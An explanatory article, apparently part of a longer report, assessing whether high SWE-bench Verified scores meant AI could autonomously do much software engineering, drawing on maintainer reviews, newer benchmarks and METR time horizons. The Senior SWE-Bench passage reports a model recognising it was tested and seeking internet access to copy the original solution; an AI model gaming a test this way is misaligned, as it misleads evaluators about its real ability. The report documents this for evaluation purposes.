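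Mythos Preview improved almost as much on SWE-bench Pro as on SWE-bench Verified. Its odds of success were 3.1 times those of Opus 4.6 on Pro and 3.7 times on Verified. If memorized Verified tasks had produced most of the jump, the gain on Pro should have been much smaller. Point Estimate finds a larger difference when it compares each score with the earlier trend on the same test, with Mythos Preview about three months ahead on Pro and ten months ahead on Verified. But it attributes the ten-month lead partly to the long plateau in Verified scores, which had flattened the trend.

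SWE-bench Pro also has problems. Point Estimate read the values off Anthropic's chart of memorisation estimates and found a higher median for Pro (42%) than for Verified (35%). Either the answers to Pro had leaked more than people thought, or the estimates are unreliable, which would make the filter unreliable too. The chart also implies a Pro score of 84.8% for Mythos Preview, seven points above the 77.8% that Anthropic reports everywhere else. Anthropic said in April that SWE-bench Pro had no public leakage of solutions, but by June it described the leakage as "reduced". Machine Herald reports that Datacurve found the test accepted wrong answers 8.5% of the time.

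Still, the two tests rank Anthropic's models in almost the same order. The exception is Opus 5, which has the highest score on Verified but is slightly behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Pro. The gaps between these three are about a point on either test, too small to mean much.

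## Whether a score above 90% meant that AI could do software engineering

A model that scores above 90% on SWE-bench Verified can fix most small, clearly described bugs in well-known Python projects without help. Amodei suspected that a score of "90, 95%" would represent a broader ability to do "a significant fraction" of software engineering tasks autonomously. By late 2026 AI was doing a good deal of such work, but the best evidence of that comes from outside SWE-bench, and people were still specifying, supervising and reviewing much of the work.

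### What the claim could mean

Amodei didn't say how large a "significant" fraction was or how to measure it. A five-line bug fix counts as much as a month-long redesign of a payment system if every task counts equally, but hardly at all if tasks are weighted by working time. "Autonomously" could mean that nobody helps the model while it works, or that people can use the result without checking or redoing it.

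A SWE-bench score is the share of small, well-specified tasks that a model finishes without help. If Amodei meant only that AI could do such tasks, his claim is true almost by definition of any model that scores above 90%. Researchers can also test whether maintainers would accept a model's code and how long the tasks it finishes alone can be. No benchmark can measure the share of engineers' working time that AI could take over, because that would require a representative sample of everything engineers do.

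Like Amodei, OpenAI treated the test as a measure of autonomy. It released SWE-bench Verified as part of its work to track how far models can act on their own, and made the ability to complete software engineering tasks autonomously a key part of its "Medium" risk level.

Amodei excluded over-trained models only when discussing a score of 100%, but he presumably meant to exclude them at 90 to 95% too. The models that passed 90% had memorised some of the answers, so a strict reader could say that none of them counts. One can still ask what those models could do outside the benchmark.

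### What the 500 tasks cover

Brand and Denain (2025) reviewed the benchmark for Epoch AI in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, when the best scores were between 70% and 80%. They concluded that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python projects on their own, but they did not think it would show much about software engineering as a whole.

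Most of the tasks are short, and the human fixes are small. The fixes changed an average of five lines for tasks under 15 minutes, 14 lines for tasks of 15 minutes to an hour, and 50 lines for tasks of one to four hours. Only three tasks would take longer than four hours.

Only 45 tasks would take more than an hour, so a model could score 91% without solving any of them. A score of 95% would require solving at least 20 of the 45. Real models' failures aren't confined to the longer tasks, but a score of 90% still doesn't guarantee that a model can do longer work.

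The time estimates may be too low. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had engineers attempt four of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Brand and Denain think the sample is too small for firm conclusions, and they don't know how familiar the engineers were with the projects.

The tasks also lack variety. Nearly half come from one project, Django, and the five largest projects supply over 80%. Amazon classified 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. Half the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

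The tasks are this narrow because of how the researchers chose them. Requiring a change to the project's tests favours small, isolated bugs, and OpenAI screened out vague requests. But working out what a vague request means is a large part of an engineer's job, as are designing systems and deciding which features to build. SWE-bench Verified tests almost none of this, so even a fair score of 100% would be little evidence that AI could do it.

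### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A code change can pass the hidden tests and still be unusable. METR (2026) asked four active maintainers from three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written pull requests as they would any others. The pull requests covered 95 of the 500 tasks and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 had passed the hidden tests.

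The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. For comparison, they reviewed 47 of the original human fixes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' results by 0.68 to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing.

On average, the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Even after METR's adjustment, roughly half of the passing changes were not good enough to merge. The five models solved about 56% of the tasks according to the tests and about 32% according to the maintainers, on a scale where the human fixes score 100%.

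Maintainers rejected some of the changes for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions. They rejected others for more serious faults, either breaking other code or failing to fix the reported problem. METR also tried a looser standard, which a change met if it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human fixes met this standard, but the gap between the test results and the maintainers' judgments remained.

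No model in the study came close to 90%, so any estimate for later models is an extrapolation. If maintainers kept accepting the same proportion of passing changes, a model that scored 90% on the tests would score about 51% by their standard. If the gap between the two scores stayed at METR's average of 24 points, the model would score 66%. Newer models may beat both figures, since the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. METR found weak evidence that the gap was widening over time, but the trend was not statistically significant when METR counted only models that had held the record.

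METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a pull request after review. The maintainers also had no automated checks, and may have recognised some of the old human fixes. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

The study matters most for the stricter sense of "autonomously". A model is still useful if a maintainer rejects half of its work that passes the tests, but someone has to read all of that work to decide what to reject.

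### Stricter tests

Two benchmarks from 2026 include this kind of judgement in their scores. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a test of whether a maintainer would merge a model's change. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain and set criteria for correctness, style, scope and the quality of the model's own tests. They spent over 40 hours on each task.

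Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the tasks larger and the requests less complete. A request might report a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, and the model should find and fix both. OpenAI counted some unstated requirements in SWE-bench Verified as flaws. Cognition leaves some requirements unstated on purpose, but only where a careful engineer could infer them from the request and the existing code.

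Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score in Cognition's October results, 45.5%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Its predecessor, Fable 5, had already passed 90% on SWE-bench Verified.

A FrontierCode score is a weighted total of the criteria a solution meets, and a solution that fails any essential criterion gets zero, so these percentages do not mean that the models solved about half the tasks. Human developers might not score close to 100% either. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition's checks often found overlooked cases in the merged code. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", but it labels *FrontierCode 1.1*, the previous version, "Not enough info".

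Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel AI, gives two scores. The basic score leaves out matters of taste, and the "tasteful" score also requires good design. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports results for several models that also have SWE-bench Verified scores.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Senior SWE-Bench, basic | Senior SWE-Bench, tasteful |
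|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 56.8% | 15.9% |

Fable 5 was 12 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified but 10 points behind it on the basic score. When design was also counted, Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as GPT-5.5. A high score on SWE-bench Verified therefore did not reliably indicate which model would complete more of these harder tasks, let alone how many.

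Fable 5 did better on open-ended tasks that involved designing and building a feature, with a tasteful score of 45.0%. SWE-bench Verified mostly leaves out this type of work, and the model could do a substantial part of it. But in 49% of the runs that Ehrenberg checked, the model also showed signs of recognizing that it was taking a test. In one run it looked for internet access so it could consult the original developers' solution. Ehrenberg has since restricted internet access and, by default, reports scores on only the 88 of 100 tasks where no model had successfully cheated.

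### How long a task AI can finish alone

METR's main measure of autonomy is the time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long a task takes a skilled person. METR pays professionals to complete a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records their times. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model's predicted success rate is 50%. It does not measure how long the model itself works, which is usually several times less.

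Time horizons kept rising while SWE-bench Verified scores barely changed. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had almost the same score, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts their time horizons at about 5 and 12 hours. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. When Mythos Preview, the first model to score above 90%, was added, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

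METR later added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. A 27-hour horizon is much stronger evidence for Amodei's claim than any SWE-bench score, because 27 hours is more than three working days and nearly all SWE-bench tasks take under an hour.

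The exact time horizons are less certain than their trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they come with complete instructions and a program can grade the result. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who would be slower than people who know a project well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in November METR set tasks that call for judgement, asking models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

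Figures from OpenAI and Google also suggest that a 27-hour time horizon on METR's tasks does not transfer to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the task lengths that the two companies reported for their own work with estimates of METR's time horizon for the same models. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the estimates from a general index of AI ability, so part of the difference may come from that conversion.

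Some very large projects have nevertheless succeeded. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude rewrote about 535,000 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

No task in SWE-bench is nearly as large as the Bun port. But a port is unusually well suited to AI, because the old program defines what the new one should do and can be used to check it. Claude therefore did not have to decide what to build, and it also had some supervision. The port shows that AI can do a huge amount of engineering work in the right conditions, which supports a generous reading of "significant fraction" better than a strict reading of "autonomously".

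### The separate forecast about 90% of code

People easily confuse the SWE-bench forecast with one Amodei made in March 2025, when he said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The March forecast is about how much of the code in real projects AI writes, whereas the SWE-bench forecast is about the share of test tasks a model passes. Both came due in the second half of 2025. Amodei also said in March that programmers would still have to specify the overall design, so he was not predicting full autonomy.

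A little over seven months later, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, judged that the forecast had probably failed, even if it applied only to Anthropic. Amodei had told the businessman Marc Benioff that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this to "on many teams", "not uniformly". Redwood believed that AI was writing about 90% of merged code on a minority of teams, and more like 50% across the company. It based this partly on private conversations with employees, so outsiders cannot check the figure. It also guessed that even if AI did write 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write a lot of code of little value.

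Amodei accepted much of this distinction in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026. He maintained that the forecast had come true "at least at some places", but called 90% of lines of code "a very weak criterion". He then set out harder milestones. The first is for AI to write 100% of lines, and the second is for it to do 90% of engineers' tasks from start to finish, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos. The third is for it to do 100% of the tasks that engineers do today, and the last is a 90% fall in demand for engineers.

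The "significant fraction" of November 2024 falls somewhere between the milestones about lines of code and the milestone of 90% of tasks. Amodei told Patel that AI was "already almost there for software engineering", but he expected models to need another one or two years to take over coding from start to finish. The best SWE-bench Verified score at the time was about 81%. He evidently thought that models could do much of the work before they reached 90% on the test, and he distinguished doing much of the work from doing all of it.

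### What happened to programmers' output

Patel asked Amodei where all the new software was, if AI had become so good at writing it. Two studies from later in 2026 partly answer this, but both measure people working with AI rather than AI working alone.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later had to undo did not rise. This is encouraging, because careless work should have led to more reversals. But developers who are told to double their output can raise the number of pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

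*AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) reports that the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. At the upper end, developers were doing more than twice as much coding for each release. The extra code may have improved the products in ways that a count of releases misses. Otherwise, the most likely explanation is that writing code was not the main limit on releases, and SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes, measures little besides writing code.
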